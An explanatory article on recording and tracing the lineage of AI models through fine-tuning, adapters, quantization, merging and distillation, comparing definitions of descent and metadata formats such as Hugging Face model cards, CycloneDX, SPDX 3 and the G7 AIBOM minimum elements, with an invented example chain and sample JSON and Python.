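# Model Lineage Records: Tracing AI Agents Back to Their Base Models

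## What is a model lineage record, and when is one model descended from another?

A model lineage record is a machine-readable description of which earlier models went into an AI model and what step turned each one into the next. If the model runs inside a larger system, such as a customer-service bot, the record can cover that system too. People want these records because most people who deploy a model didn't train it from scratch. They download someone else's model, change it a little, and often publish the result, which others then change and publish in turn. After a few rounds of this, it is hard to tell whose work a deployed model is based on.

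A model's *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that it learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Developers save copies of the weights during training, and each copy is a *checkpoint*. Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, starts from random weights and trains the model on a huge amount of text. When another developer starts from the pretrained model, that model becomes the developer's *base model*. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset.

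A developer can get a similar result with fewer resources by training an *adapter*, a small set of weights added to a frozen base model. In the most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the change to each weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the adapted matrix is W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 16 hold 131,072 between them, less than 1% as many. The developer can release the adapter as a separate file, or add BA to W and release the sum.

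*Quantization* stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model needs less memory. Eight billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits each. *Merging* combines the weights of two or more models into one, in the simplest case by averaging corresponding weights. *Distillation* trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A *deployed agent* is a running system that uses a model with tools, instructions and permissions to carry out tasks.

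In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected the metadata of every model on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and kept those with a usable link to a parent. Their network has 61,386 base models, 243,502 fine-tuned models, 270,177 adapters, 124,908 quantized models and 14,455 merges.

### From a family tree to a graph

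*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) represents model descent as a family tree. The base model is the root, an arrow runs from each parent to every model fine-tuned from it, and every model except the root has exactly one parent. A single "parent" field per model is therefore enough to store the whole history. Several unrelated trees make a forest.

Merging spoils it. Suppose one developer fine-tunes a base model on legal documents, a second fine-tunes the same base on medical ones, and a third averages the two. The average has two parents, and two separate routes lead from it back to the base. A single parent field would lose one of them, along with whatever training data lay on that route. In the network that Wei and colleagues built, NVIDIA's Eagle2.5-8B has several parents, among them a Google image encoder and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which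 is itself a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B. (They class that link as a merge, though joining an image encoder to a language model is a rather different operation from averaging two sets of weights.)

Merges make up only about 2 per cent of that network, but anything built on a merged model also inherits both lines of ancestry. Merging is also concentrated among language models, where lineage disputes are most likely. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found it about 35 times more common there than in computer vision.

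The Model Atlas uses a directed acyclic graph, G = (V, E), instead of a tree. Each node in V is a model at one point in its training, and each edge (u, v) in E is a transformation of weights that turned model u into model v. The graph is directed because its edges point from parent to child, and acyclic because no path along them returns to its starting point. This holds as long as nobody can build a model from its own descendant. Node details include the licence, creation date and measured performance, and edge details include the type of step, training data and settings.

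Model u is an ancestor of model v if a path of arrows leads from u to v. Each node represents a model at one point in training, so retraining a model creates a new node, even if the developer uploads the retrained model under the old name.

### An invented chain

Take a fictitious Norwegian shoe shop and the five models behind its customer-service agent. All the names are made up.

| Name | Maker | What the maker did |
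|---|---|---|
| Alder-Base | Corrin Labs, a large AI developer | Pretrained 8 billion weights from a random start and published them |
| Alder-Norsk | A research group at Halden University | Continued pretraining on Norwegian text |
| Alder-Chat | Brevik AI, a start-up | Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations |
| Alder-Shop | Tillwise, a maker of retail software | Trained a LoRA adapter on support transcripts and merged it into the weights |
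| Alder-Shop-Q4 | "mossbank", a volunteer uploader | Quantized the weights from 16 bits to 4 |
| Parcel Desk | Kestrel Shoes, an online shop | Built an agent on Alder-Shop-Q4 that can look up orders and issue refunds |

Continued pretraining trains the base model further on new raw text, using the same method that produced it. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good replies to prompts. This step complicates the chain because about a third of the replies Brevik AI used came from Quill, a closed model that another company rents out over the internet. Brevik never had Quill's weights.

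Tillwise's adapter began as a separate file, so the graph could show it as its own node and give Alder-Shop two parents. If Tillwise keeps the file to itself, a note on the edge from Alder-Chat is enough, but the adapter needs a node if Tillwise publishes it and others start using it. The arrow to Parcel Desk differs from the rest because Kestrel Shoes wrote instructions and connected some tools but changed no weights. It could switch Parcel Desk to a different model without changing the graph of models.

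A good record of this chain lets someone at Kestrel, or an outside investigator, find out what Parcel Desk is made from and who changed the model along the way. They can trace the arrows backwards from Parcel Desk to Alder-Base. Each arrow is labelled with the maker and the step, so they can also see that the model passed through four organizations and a volunteer, none of whom Kestrel has probably dealt with.

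A lineage record can help show what an agent may have inherited. Horwitz and colleagues point out that a descendant takes on its ancestors' training data along with their weights, and that a known bias in an ancestor is a reason to check its descendants for the same bias. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) note in *Models don't have passports* that lineage evidence can identify a pathway by which a flaw might have persisted, but finding out whether it did takes separate testing.

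The last question is what else shares the agent's ancestors. Answering it means following the graph back up to those ancestors and then down every other branch. If researchers find a hidden fault in Alder-Norsk, every model made from it is suspect, including ones that Kestrel has never heard of. But if the fault arose when mossbank quantized the weights, Tillwise's own copy does not have it.

### Cisco's definition of descent

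People don't agree on when to draw an arrow between two models, though everything so far has assumed they do. W3C, the web's standards body, offers the broadest starting point. It defines provenance as a record of the people, institutions, entities and activities involved in "producing, influencing, or delivering" a thing. For a language model, "influencing" could include much of the industry.

The most detailed attempt to narrow this down is the Model Provenance Constitution, which Cisco, the networking and security company, published in April 2026. It confines provenance to "the verifiable derivation history of a model's trained weights". A pair of models has a link if at least one of five conditions holds:

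- Direct descent: training of one model started from a trained checkpoint of the other.
- Indirect descent: one model is the distillation teacher of the other.
- Mechanical transformation: someone quantized, pruned, merged or reformatted one to get the other. (Pruning deletes part of a network.)
- Identity: the two are byte-for-byte copies.
- Transitivity: any sequence of the above connects them.

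Nine mechanisms fall under these, each a concrete operation that Cisco has seen in practice: copying and reformatting, fine-tuning, continued pretraining, derivation with a changed vocabulary, knowledge distillation, structural modification that keeps some of the weights, quantization and compression, adapters, and merging. The Alder chain uses continued pretraining, fine-tuning, an adapter, and quantization, so Alder-Shop-Q4 clearly descends from Alder-Base by transitivity.

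The more contentious half is a list of eight exclusions, resemblances that Cisco does not accept as descent:

- Independent reproduction. Open LLaMA has the same architecture as Meta's Llama-2, but its developers trained it from scratch.
- Different sizes in one family, such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B.
- Different training corpora under a related name. T5 and mT5 share part of a name and had separate training from scratch.
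- Separate training runs that started from the same random seed.
- Architectural convergence, where different teams arrive at similar designs.
- Coincidental dimensions, where two models happen to have the same size or shape.
- A shared vocabulary with no transfer of weights.
- A shared training objective.

Cisco excludes so much for practical reasons. If similar architecture counted as descent, one licence could apply to every model with a common design, and a security alert about one model would also flag hundreds of unrelated models.

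The document also requires evidence for each link, which can be official documentation that names the parent and the method, direct examination of the checkpoints, or a third-party analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited. Names and similar architecture are not enough. When the evidence is ambiguous, it treats the two models as unrelated. Cisco's reason is that a false link leads directly to a licensing accusation or an incident notice, whereas later reviews and audits should catch a missed link.

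That rule is sound for making accusations but poor for a security team. Suppose the fault in Alder-Norsk is real and the lineage records for another company's agent are unclear. Treating the doubtful model as unrelated leaves it running, when checking it would take an afternoon. The promised later review also becomes less likely once a database lists the two models as independent. A third label, "unknown", is a simple fix, and Cisco's own researchers have in effect used one. In their August 2026 study with VAIL, a company that fingerprints models by their behaviour, Chang and colleagues state that a model whose parentage rests only on its name would "remain unclassified" until better evidence turned up.

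Cisco also has a commercial interest in this definition. On its *AI Supply Chain Risk Management* page, it offers to check a model's provenance and licence compliance before the model enters a customer's systems. Cisco says it wrote the definition because its fingerprinting software needed a standard to measure against. The product may have shaped the definition, but the treatment of distillation is some evidence against this. Cisco counts distillation as descent even though its tool failed on some heavily shrunken distilled models, as Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) noted.

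### Distillation, where no weights change hands

Distillation is hard to fit into any definition of descent based on weights. The student model can have a different architecture and start from its own random weights, so it need not copy any of the teacher's. Training adjusts the student's weights until its outputs resemble the teacher's. Cisco calls this indirect weight derivation, which is defensible because the teacher's weights causally influence the student's, but so do many other things.

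*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) uses a narrower definition than Cisco's. It tests the null hypothesis that two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, are statistically independent, treating only the starting weights as random. Two models with separate random starts therefore count as independent even if both learned from the same data or one is a distillation of the other. Cisco would count a distilled model and its teacher as linked. Given some assumptions about the training, the narrower definition makes it possible to compute an exact probability of seeing so much similarity by chance.

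The two definitions also disagree about random seeds, but in the opposite direction. Two training runs that use the same architecture and seed can begin with identical weights, so they do not meet Stanford's condition of independent starts, yet Cisco's definition of lineage excludes them. Cisco's rule is better for most purposes because untrained weights carry no data, no bias and nobody's work.

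Then there is Quill. Brevik AI trained Alder-Chat on text that Quill wrote, and Chang and colleagues report that under the Constitution "formal" distillation makes a link while training on synthetic data alone currently does not. It is hard to see why so much should hang on that. Write p_T(y|x) for the probability that the teacher gives answer y to prompt x, and p_S(y|x) for the student's. A student that sees the teacher's full probabilities is trying to minimize

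−Σ_y p_T(y|x) log p_S(y|x).

A student that sees only written answers minimizes −log p_S(y|x) on each of them. If the answers are unfiltered samples from the teacher, the loss averaged over many answers is the same sum, so this student learns from a noisier version of the same target. The differences of degree are real, since Brevik used Quill for a third of one late training stage, and a student with access to the full probabilities learns much more from each example. Still, the boundary falls on a continuum, and Cisco itself lists synthetic-data pipelines among the open frontiers that may force a revision.

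Licences mostly define descent more broadly. In Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, a "Model Derivative" includes any model trained on Gemma's synthetic output to make it perform similarly to Gemma. Meta's Llama 4 licence is broader still on one point, because it doesn't require that the new model be intended to perform like Llama. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) summarizes the licence as requiring anyone who distributes a model created or trained using Llama 4 or its outputs to put "Llama" at the start of the model's name.

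*Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil language model that might be the legal derivative of a model with which it shares no weights and hardly any abilities. The developers trained it from scratch, so it has no ancestors by weights. However, some of its training text came from scanned pages, which they converted to text with another model. That model's licence treats any other model trained substantially on its output as a derivative. The developers wrote to ask for permission and had not received it by 26 October 2026. They chose the permissive Apache licence for their own model, with the warning that it covers only their own rights in the weights.

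### Two sizes of a family, and a shared tokenizer

A difference in size doesn't rule out descent between two models in the same family, because some developers now make the small model out of the large one. Zhu and colleagues showed that Meta's Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters came from pruning Llama 3.1-8B, and they identified which layers of the larger model each layer of the smaller ones derives from. In other families, the developer may well train each size separately, and nobody can copy the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model straight into a 13-billion one.

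That counts as descent under Cisco's own third condition, but someone who applied the exclusions literally would see "same family, different size" and classify the pair as unrelated. Chang and colleagues later used safer wording, writing that a shared family name does not establish provenance "when taken alone". All eight exclusions are better read as similar warnings about weak evidence.

Sharing a tokenizer does not make one model a descendant of another. A tokenizer splits text into pieces and gives each piece a number, which the model takes as input. Developers often publish it as a separate file, and anyone can use that file with freshly randomized weights, which contain nothing the original model's weights learned. A different tokenizer does not rule out descent either, because a developer can swap the vocabulary of a copied model, whether for an honest reason such as supporting a new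 language or to hide the parent. Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* therefore reports a tokenizer score for context but does not use it to reach a verdict. A security inventory still has good reason to list the tokenizer as a component, though not as a parent, because any fault in it would travel with the file.

### Wider and narrower definitions

*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) uses one of the broader definitions. It counts anything upstream that affects a model's training or weights as a direct dependency, including models that wrote or filtered training text and the data behind those models. Models that only guided decisions, for example in evaluations, count as indirect dependencies.

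Their software, ModSleuth, traced four unusually well-documented releases through papers, code and model cards (the documents developers publish with their models). It found 1,654 dependencies that a language model confirmed against the cited sources. Of these, 813 were training datasets and 350 were operations, such as generating or filtering the data, mostly done by other models. Another 463 were indirect, and only 28 (1.7 per cent) were descent by weights.

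That last figure is easy to over-read because the total includes so many datasets. If we count only the 350 data operations and the 28 weight links, the weight links' share rises to about 7 per cent. The four releases are also large projects with elaborate training data. For an ordinary upload to Hugging Face, such as a quantized copy of a known model, the weight link probably accounts for most of the lineage. But for the big releases that everyone else builds on, a record of weights alone would leave out most of the models that contributed to the training. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, call this the hidden heritage problem, in which a user can't tell whether a model's refusal habits or moral framing came from an undisclosed upstream system.

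Under the wide definition, it is hard to decide how distant a connection still counts. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 learned partly from mathematical web pages picked by a classifier, which had itself learned from quality ratings produced by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. It is unclear whether this makes SmolLM3 a relative of Llama. Meta's licence for Llama 3 forbids using the model's outputs to improve other language models, and Adhikesaven and colleagues leave open whether the ban covers ratings at that distance. Their chains run up to eight steps, and the full graph for the four releases has 9,112 edges.

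The definitions agree only on the easy case. The entries below apply each definition to a pair of models with no other connection.

| How model B relates to model A | Cisco | Zhu and colleagues | Google, for Gemma | Adhikesaven and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is a fine-tune of A | Linked | Not independent | Derivative | Direct dependency |
| B learned to match A's output probabilities | Linked | Independent | Derivative | Direct dependency |
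| B learned from text that A wrote | Not linked | Independent | Derivative, if the aim was similar performance | Direct dependency |
| A only filtered B's training data | Not linked | Independent | Probably not a derivative | Direct dependency |
| B uses A's tokenizer | Not linked | Independent | Probably not a derivative | Arguable |

Which column to prefer depends on how the answer will be used. A company about to accuse a rival of copying its model needs a narrow definition, based on an event that either happened or didn't and a test with a known error rate. A team tracing a backdoor (a hidden trigger that someone planted in a model) needs every weight link and every distillation, including doubtful ones. An auditor looking for the source of a political slant also needs the models that wrote the training text, as does anyone who uses one model to grade another and wants the two not to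 be closely related. In a licence dispute, the general definition hardly matters, because the parties will argue over the definition in the licence.

Some concerns about a model can't be resolved by tracing its descent, however descent is defined. Chang and colleagues discuss governments and buyers who sort models by country. Of 46 models that NVIDIA has released under its Nemotron name, 27 started from weights in Alibaba's Qwen family, nine from Meta's Llama and ten from NVIDIA's own. Even the last ten may have been trained on text that Qwen generated. This ancestry matters to a buyer worried about inherited flaws, but it doesn't show whether Alibaba could read customers' messages or switch the model off. That depends on who hosts the model and who can update it.

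It is therefore better for a record to describe what happened on each edge than to give each pair of models a bare yes or no, so that readers can apply their own test. In the Alder chain, Brevik AI would list Alder-Norsk as the model whose weights it started from, and Quill as the source of about a third of the example replies, with the date and the terms of service it had accepted. A lawyer for Quill's owner and an engineer at Kestrel Shoes could then read the same two entries and reach different conclusions about whether Alder-Chat descends from Quill, each correct for its purpose.

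## How is a chain of models written so that software can read it?

The Alder chain fits into about thirty lines of JSON, a text format that stores data as name-value pairs and that almost any programming language can read. The record includes *hashes*. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. SHA-256, a common way to compute hashes, produces 64 characters, shortened here to eight. The companies, hashes and dates are fictitious.

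```json
{
  "models": [
    {"id": "corrin/alder-base", "sha256": "7c1e40b2",
     "parents": [], "step": "pretraining",
     "date": "2026-01-14", "party": "Corrin Labs"},

    {"id": "halden/alder-norsk", "sha256": "c0449ea1",
     "parents": ["7c1e40b2"], "step": "continued-pretraining",
     "date": "2026-03-02", "party": "Halden University"},

    {"id": "brevik/alder-chat", "sha256": "19d8f35c",
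     "parents": ["c0449ea1"], "step": "supervised-fine-tuning",
     "learned_from_outputs_of": [{"id": "quill", "sha256": null}],
     "date": "2026-04-20", "party": "Brevik AI"},

    {"id": "tillwise/alder-shop", "sha256": "a2570e6d",
     "parents": ["19d8f35c"], "step": "adapter-merged",
     "date": "2026-06-09", "party": "Tillwise"},

    {"id": "mossbank/alder-shop-q4", "sha256": "e61b07d4",
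     "parents": ["a2570e6d"], "step": "quantization",
     "date": "2026-06-12", "party": "mossbank"}
  ],
  "agents": [
    {"id": "kestrel/parcel-desk", "runs_on": "e61b07d4",
     "date": "2026-08-31", "party": "Kestrel Shoes"}
  ]
}
```

The `parents` list identifies each earlier model by its hash, since a retrained model can keep its old name. If Brevik AI retrained Alder-Chat, Tillwise's entry would still point to the weights that Tillwise used. Alder-Base has an empty list because it has no parent. Leaving the list out would be ambiguous, since the author might have forgotten it.

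Quill has its own field because Brevik received none of its weights. Its hash is `null`, JSON's value for something missing, because Brevik has no file to compute a hash from. If Quill's owner has updated it since, the date on Alder-Chat is the best remaining evidence of which version generated the replies.

Tillwise kept its adapter private, so the step `adapter-merged` is the only trace of it. Parcel Desk, which is not a model, is in a separate list. The record contains only what each party chose to write down. Mossbank could have entered any parent, and catching a false one takes signatures and a check of the files.

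### Searching up the chain and down it

A few lines of Python can search the record in both directions.

```python
models = {m["sha256"]: m for m in record["models"]}

def ancestors(h):
    found = set()
    for p in models[h]["parents"]:
        found |= {p} | ancestors(p)
    return found

def descendants(h):
    return {m for m in models if h in ancestors(m)}
```

The first line builds an index so the program can look up a model by its hash. The `ancestors` function collects a model's parents, then their parents, and so on until it reaches an empty list. It keeps them in a set, which holds each item only once, so a base model shared by both sides of a merge does not appear twice.

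Say someone at Kestrel wants to know what Parcel Desk is made from. It runs on e61b07d4, and `ancestors("e61b07d4")` returns a2570e6d (Alder-Shop), 19d8f35c (Alder-Chat), c0449ea1 (Alder-Norsk) and 7c1e40b2 (Alder-Base). The `party` entries show whom to write to about each.

People usually search down the chain after finding a fault in a model. If researchers find a backdoor in Alder-Norsk, `descendants("c0449ea1")` returns Alder-Chat, Alder-Shop and Alder-Shop-Q4. Comparing those three hashes with the `runs_on` entries shows that Parcel Desk runs on one of them.

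Tracing a model's descendants is much less reliable than tracing its ancestors. Developers know which model they started from, so each can record their model's parent. But nobody at Halden University knows everyone who has downloaded Alder-Norsk. Kestrel's file covers only the branch leading to its own agent, and the other models built on Alder-Norsk are in other people's files. To find them, someone has to collect the records in one place.

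### Hugging Face's `base_model` field

Hugging Face is the nearest thing to such a collection. Each model there has a repository, which is a folder with its full edit history, and the model card is a file in that folder. The card begins with a block of metadata in YAML, a format much like JSON but with less punctuation. Under the rules in Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, mossbank would need two lines:

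```yaml
base_model: tillwise/alder-shop
base_model_relation: quantized
```

`base_model` holds the parent's identifier on the site, made up of an account name and a repository name. For a merge, the uploader lists two or more identifiers. `base_model_relation` takes the value `finetune`, `adapter`, `quantized` or `merge`. If the uploader leaves it out, the site infers a value.

The links on the cards all point from child to parent. The site reads every card and reverses the links, so Tillwise's page would show Alder-Shop-Q4 among its quantized versions even if Tillwise had never heard of mossbank. The resulting *model tree* shows a model's parent and its fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized copies.

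Users can search the whole site by the same data. Hugging Face's *Filter Models page by Base Models only* (2026) announced a switch that shows only base models and a filter that lists derived models of one type, such as adapters. A fine-tune whose uploader left `base_model` blank would presumably be shown as a base model. For longer chains, the *Hugging Face Model Derivatives Explorer* counts a model's children, then their children, for up to ten rounds.

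Both people and software fill in the field. In *add base model metadata*, davanstrien, a member of Hugging Face's staff, proposed the missing line for one of IBM's models to "create a nice model tree", and the proposal was accepted. Some training software now writes the card automatically. The publishing tool from Thinking Machines, which rents out model training, recognizes an adapter from its files and labels it as one, but the user still supplies the name of the base model.

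Four relation types are too few to describe the Alder chain. Halden's continued pretraining and Brevik's supervised fine-tuning are both labeled `finetune`. No type covers distillation or training on another model's text, so Quill could appear only in the card's prose. The relation also seems to apply to the whole card, so a model with two parents gets one label for both links. This may be why Eagle2.5-8B was counted as a merge.

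The card can also have a `new_version` field, which links an old model's page to its replacement. Software should not treat that link as evidence that the replacement descends from the old model, because the developer may have trained the replacement from scratch.

A bigger problem is that `base_model` identifies a repository but not a version of it. Suppose Tillwise finds in July that Alder-Shop misstates the refund policy, retrains it and uploads the repaired weights to the same repository. Mossbank made its copy in June, so Alder-Shop-Q4 still has the fault, but the model tree now shows it as a quantized copy of the repaired model. In the text of the card, mossbank could include the June version's identifier from the repository's edit history, but a program that reads only `base_model` would miss it.

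### CycloneDX's `pedigree` field

A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of the components in a program. Software companies have exchanged SBOMs for years and use them mainly for security. When someone finds a vulnerability in a popular library, a company can search its SBOMs to find which of its products contain that library. An *AI bill of materials* (AIBOM) adds models and datasets to the inventory.

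CycloneDX is a widely used SBOM format from OWASP, a software security non-profit. It had a field for ancestry, `pedigree`, before it could describe a model. According to CycloneDX's version history, full support for `pedigree` arrived in March 2019 and the first support for AI in June 2023.

The field originated in ordinary code, and the example in CycloneDX's *Pedigree* is still a software library, which an invented company called Acme has taken from another organization and changed. The original library is listed under `ancestors` and individual edits under `commits`. Fixes are listed under `patches`, each with the changed text and the defect it repairs. The `descendants` list holds components derived from this one, and `variants` holds other versions of it. *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.Pedigree*, from the documentation for mix_sbom, a programming library that handles the format, adds that `variants`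 can cover cases "where the exact relation may not be known". This is close to an "unknown" label, which Cisco's definition of descent lacks.

CycloneDX's example for models is a fictional text-to-speech model, version 2.0, with the type `machine-learning-model`. Its `pedigree` lists one ancestor, version 0.9.0 of a model that predicts phonemes, the sounds that make up speech. The ancestor's entry links to its model card and to its `formulation`, an account of how its makers built it. The model card is itself a CycloneDX file, so it can have its own pedigree, and a program can follow the chain from file to file.

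The training data is recorded outside the pedigree as a separate component with its own label, and the model's `datasets` field refers to that label. An auditor can then search for every model trained on a given dataset without reading descriptions.

For a specification's own example it is rather lax. The ancestor has a version number but no hash and no publisher, and the version of the dataset is "SNAPSHOT", which could mean a copy from any day. CycloneDX does allow hashes on a component, and an ancestor is an ordinary component entry, so a careful author can do better. Halden's entry might look like this, with the full 64 characters in a real file:

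```json
{"type": "machine-learning-model",
 "name": "alder-norsk", "version": "1.0",
 "pedigree": {"ancestors": [
   {"type": "machine-learning-model",
    "name": "alder-base", "version": "1.0",
    "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "7c1e40b2"}]}]}}
```

`pedigree` has no field for how one model became another, so Halden would have to explain the continued pretraining in the free-text `notes` or in a separate `formulation`. Software that reads these files is unlikely to look for a LoRA adapter under `patches`, because the patch types in the documentation, such as "backport", come from programming. An adapter arguably belongs there, though, since it is a set of changes to add to the original.

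The `ancestors` field is also ambiguous. cdx-proto's *Type Alias Pedigree*, the documentation for another CycloneDX library, describes it as zero or more components from which the current one derives. If a model has two entries, they could be the two parents of a merge, or a parent and a grandparent. An author can avoid the confusion by listing only immediate parents and putting each parent's own ancestors inside its entry, but a program reading someone else's file can't rely on the author having done so.

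### SPDX 3 and its AI profile

SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, is the other widely used SBOM format. In version 3, every model, dataset or person is an *element* with its own identifier, and a relationship is a separate object that joins one element to others. The link from Alder-Norsk to its parent looks like this, leaving out the relationship's own identifier and the details of who recorded it:

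```json
{"type": "Relationship",
 "from": "urn:example:alder-norsk",
 "relationshipType": "descendantOf",
 "to": ["urn:example:alder-base"]}
```

The relationship names are meant to read as part of a sentence, here "Alder-Norsk is a descendant of Alder-Base". SPDX's *RelationshipType* lists all of them for version 3.0.1. `descendantOf` and its inverse, `ancestorOf`, record ancestry. `trainedOn` links a model to its training data, and `testedOn` links it to its test data. Halden might write `descendantOf` where Corrin Labs writes `ancestorOf`, so a search has to look for both.

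The definitions give little help with the hard cases. The entry for `descendantOf` states little more than that one element is a descendant of the other. It doesn't specify whether a distilled model descends from its teacher, or whether "descendant" includes only immediate children. Two people working honestly could write different valid files for Alder-Chat, one that lists Quill as an ancestor and one that doesn't.

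A longer way to write the link avoids some of this. SPDX has an element called a `Build`, which in ordinary software is the process that turns source code into a program. If Halden treats its training run as a `Build`, `hasInput` can connect the run to Alder-Base and the Norwegian text, `hasOutput` can connect it to Alder-Norsk, and `invokedBy` can record who ran it. This comes closest to describing each edge, as a good lineage record should, but it needs several relationships where `descendantOf` needs one.

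A *profile* in SPDX is a set of fields and rules for one subject, and the AI profile covers models. The SPDX AI Working Group gives a minimal example, a program that classifies the sentiment of a text. It has a name, a version, a download location, a subject area, the energy that one prediction uses, a training setting and a test score. It has no parent, and none is necessary. The rules in SPDX's *AI* require exactly two relationships for each model, one for its declared licence and one for its concluded licence. (The example has neither, so it would need both to conform.)

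The declared licence is the one found in the package, and the concluded licence is the one the record's author thinks applies. They can easily differ for a fine-tuned model. For example, Tillwise might publish Alder-Shop with an Apache licence, while Kestrel's lawyer concludes that Corrin's terms for Alder-Base still apply to Alder-Shop. The record must include both licences, but it can leave out the ancestry that explains why they differ.

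*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026), a report by several of the people who designed the profile, helps explain why so little is compulsory. Their working group began in 2021 and drew more than 90 contributors. It considered 103 possible fields and kept 36 across the AI and dataset profiles. In early drafts the group tried to record everything, but practitioners objected that most organizations don't keep such detailed information. The group decided to put adoption before completeness and accepted a field only if it was relevant, had a workable representation and had general agreement.

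That is a good reason to leave out, say, a full list of a model's possible biases, but a weaker reason to make the immediate parent optional. A company may not know where its training images came from, but a developer who fine-tunes a model knows which model it downloaded. More distant ancestors are harder to identify, but the whole chain is recorded if each developer lists just its model's immediate parent.

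At a conference in 2023, someone asked whether users could query fields such as energy consumption and performance metrics. Those fields held free text at the time, and the designers replaced it with structured types. The energy figure in the example is therefore a number with a unit, 0.0000036 kilowatt-hours, which a program can compare across thousands of models.

Rajbahadur and colleagues report that, after discussions in Japan in 2022, the group merged AI lineage and data lineage into a single text field called `dataCollectionProcess`, because it decided that tracking them separately would complicate adoption. Brevik could use `trainedOn` to link Alder-Chat to its set of example replies, then write in the dataset's `dataCollectionProcess` that Quill produced a third of them. A person could read about Quill there, but a program that follows relationships would stop at the dataset without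 finding Quill.

SPDX 3.1 may fix part of this. SPDX (2026) published the first release candidate for testing on 26 January and warned that features could still change. In *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, Bennet (2026) counts 76 relationship types in the candidate, up from 59. Rajbahadur and colleagues describe planned additions for fine-tuning lineage and for the identity and capabilities of agents. Bennet, who co-chairs the AI and dataset work, lists the security of agentic AI among the goals for the second candidate.

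### The G7's minimum elements

*Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) for Artificial Intelligence – Minimum Elements* lists the information that an AIBOM should contain, whatever its format. Following it is voluntary. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group wrote the document, and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published it on 12 May 2026. Cybersecurity agencies from all seven countries issued it jointly, in collaboration with the European Commission. The AI elements supplement those for ordinary software, which the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its partners listed in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published in July 2026.

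The group sorts its elements into seven clusters. One holds metadata about the AIBOM itself, such as its author and date. The other six cover the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance indicators.

The models cluster has thirteen elements, several of which suit automatic checks. Every model should have at least one machine-readable identifier and a hash, with the name of the algorithm that produced the hash. For identifiers, the group suggests common schemes that vulnerability databases already use. An author without access to the model file should state that the hash is unknown, so a program can tell whether the author lacked the file or forgot to include the hash.

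The producer element is a readable name, and the group allows several entries, such as the companies that did the pretraining and the fine-tuning. Alder-Shop could therefore list Corrin Labs, Halden University, Brevik AI and Tillwise. The list helps readers find someone to contact, but it does not show who did what, or in which order.

Authors should cover lineage in the "Model description", along with the model's capabilities and limitations, as it has no element of its own. The group's examples of what to mention include the predecessor used for fine-tuning or distillation and any known derivatives. The group therefore requests the right information and counts distillation as lineage, but it puts all of this in the one element where software will have trouble finding it.

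If Kestrel ran a checker on every AIBOM it received, the checker could confirm that the description isn't empty. "A friendly shopping assistant for Norwegian customers" would pass, although it contains no lineage. "Fine-tuned from Alder" would also pass, but the checker couldn't identify which Alder model was meant, so it couldn't open the parent's record or compare its hash with a list of faulty models, and the search up the chain would fail at the first step. If the description names no parent, the model might have none, or the author might not know it or might prefer not to disclose it. The group tells authors to mark an unknown hash as unknown but gives no such instruction for an unknown parent.

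A language model could extract the parents' names from the descriptions, much as ModSleuth did with papers and model cards. This would recover a lot, but someone would need to check the results, and it seems simpler for the author to copy the identifier into a field.

The metadata cluster offers a partial way around the problem. Its "SBOM dependency relationship" element can state that one component is "largely derived from" another. The group includes this so that authors can document forks, which are separate versions of software developed from an original. If Alder-Shop and Alder-Chat each have an entry with an identifier and a hash, this relationship can link them properly. That would be sensible, but the group doesn't tell authors to use it for models. "Largely" plainly covers a quantized copy, but it's less clear whether it covers a merge that takes a tenth of its weight from one parent.

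The group leaves implementation to others and says that the list is open to expansion. A company that records ancestry with SPDX's `descendantOf` can satisfy the guidance and also provide a checkable link. But a buyer who asks only for the G7 minimum cannot reject a supplier who provides a paragraph of prose instead. A separate element for the parent's identifier, with "none" and "unknown" as permitted answers, would close this gap and take very little effort to fill in for anyone who knows the answer.

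### Comparing the formats

The table compares what each format allows, which is more than most authors will use.

| | Hugging Face | CycloneDX | SPDX 3 | G7 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several parents | Yes, but apparently one relation type for all | Yes, though a list may mix parents and grandparents | Yes, with the same ambiguity unless the author uses a `Build` | In prose, or as several "derived from" links |
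| Exact revision of the parent | No, only a repository name | Yes, if the author adds a version and hash | Yes, if the author adds a version and hash | Only if the parent has its own entry |
| Private intermediate checkpoint | Poorly | Yes, as an entry without a download link | Yes, as an element without a download link | In prose, or as an entry of its own |
| Link from model to agent | Only for demos hosted on the site | Yes, as a component of the application | Yes, with `contains` or `dependsOn` | Yes, under "System components" |

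Developers often train in stages and publish only the last, so private checkpoints are more common than the Alder chain suggests. Suppose Tillwise first trained Alder-Chat on product manuals, kept that version private, and then trained its adapter on top. On Hugging Face, Tillwise would probably list Alder-Chat as the base model and leave out the stage in between. It could name a private repository instead, but outsiders couldn't open it or trace the chain past it.

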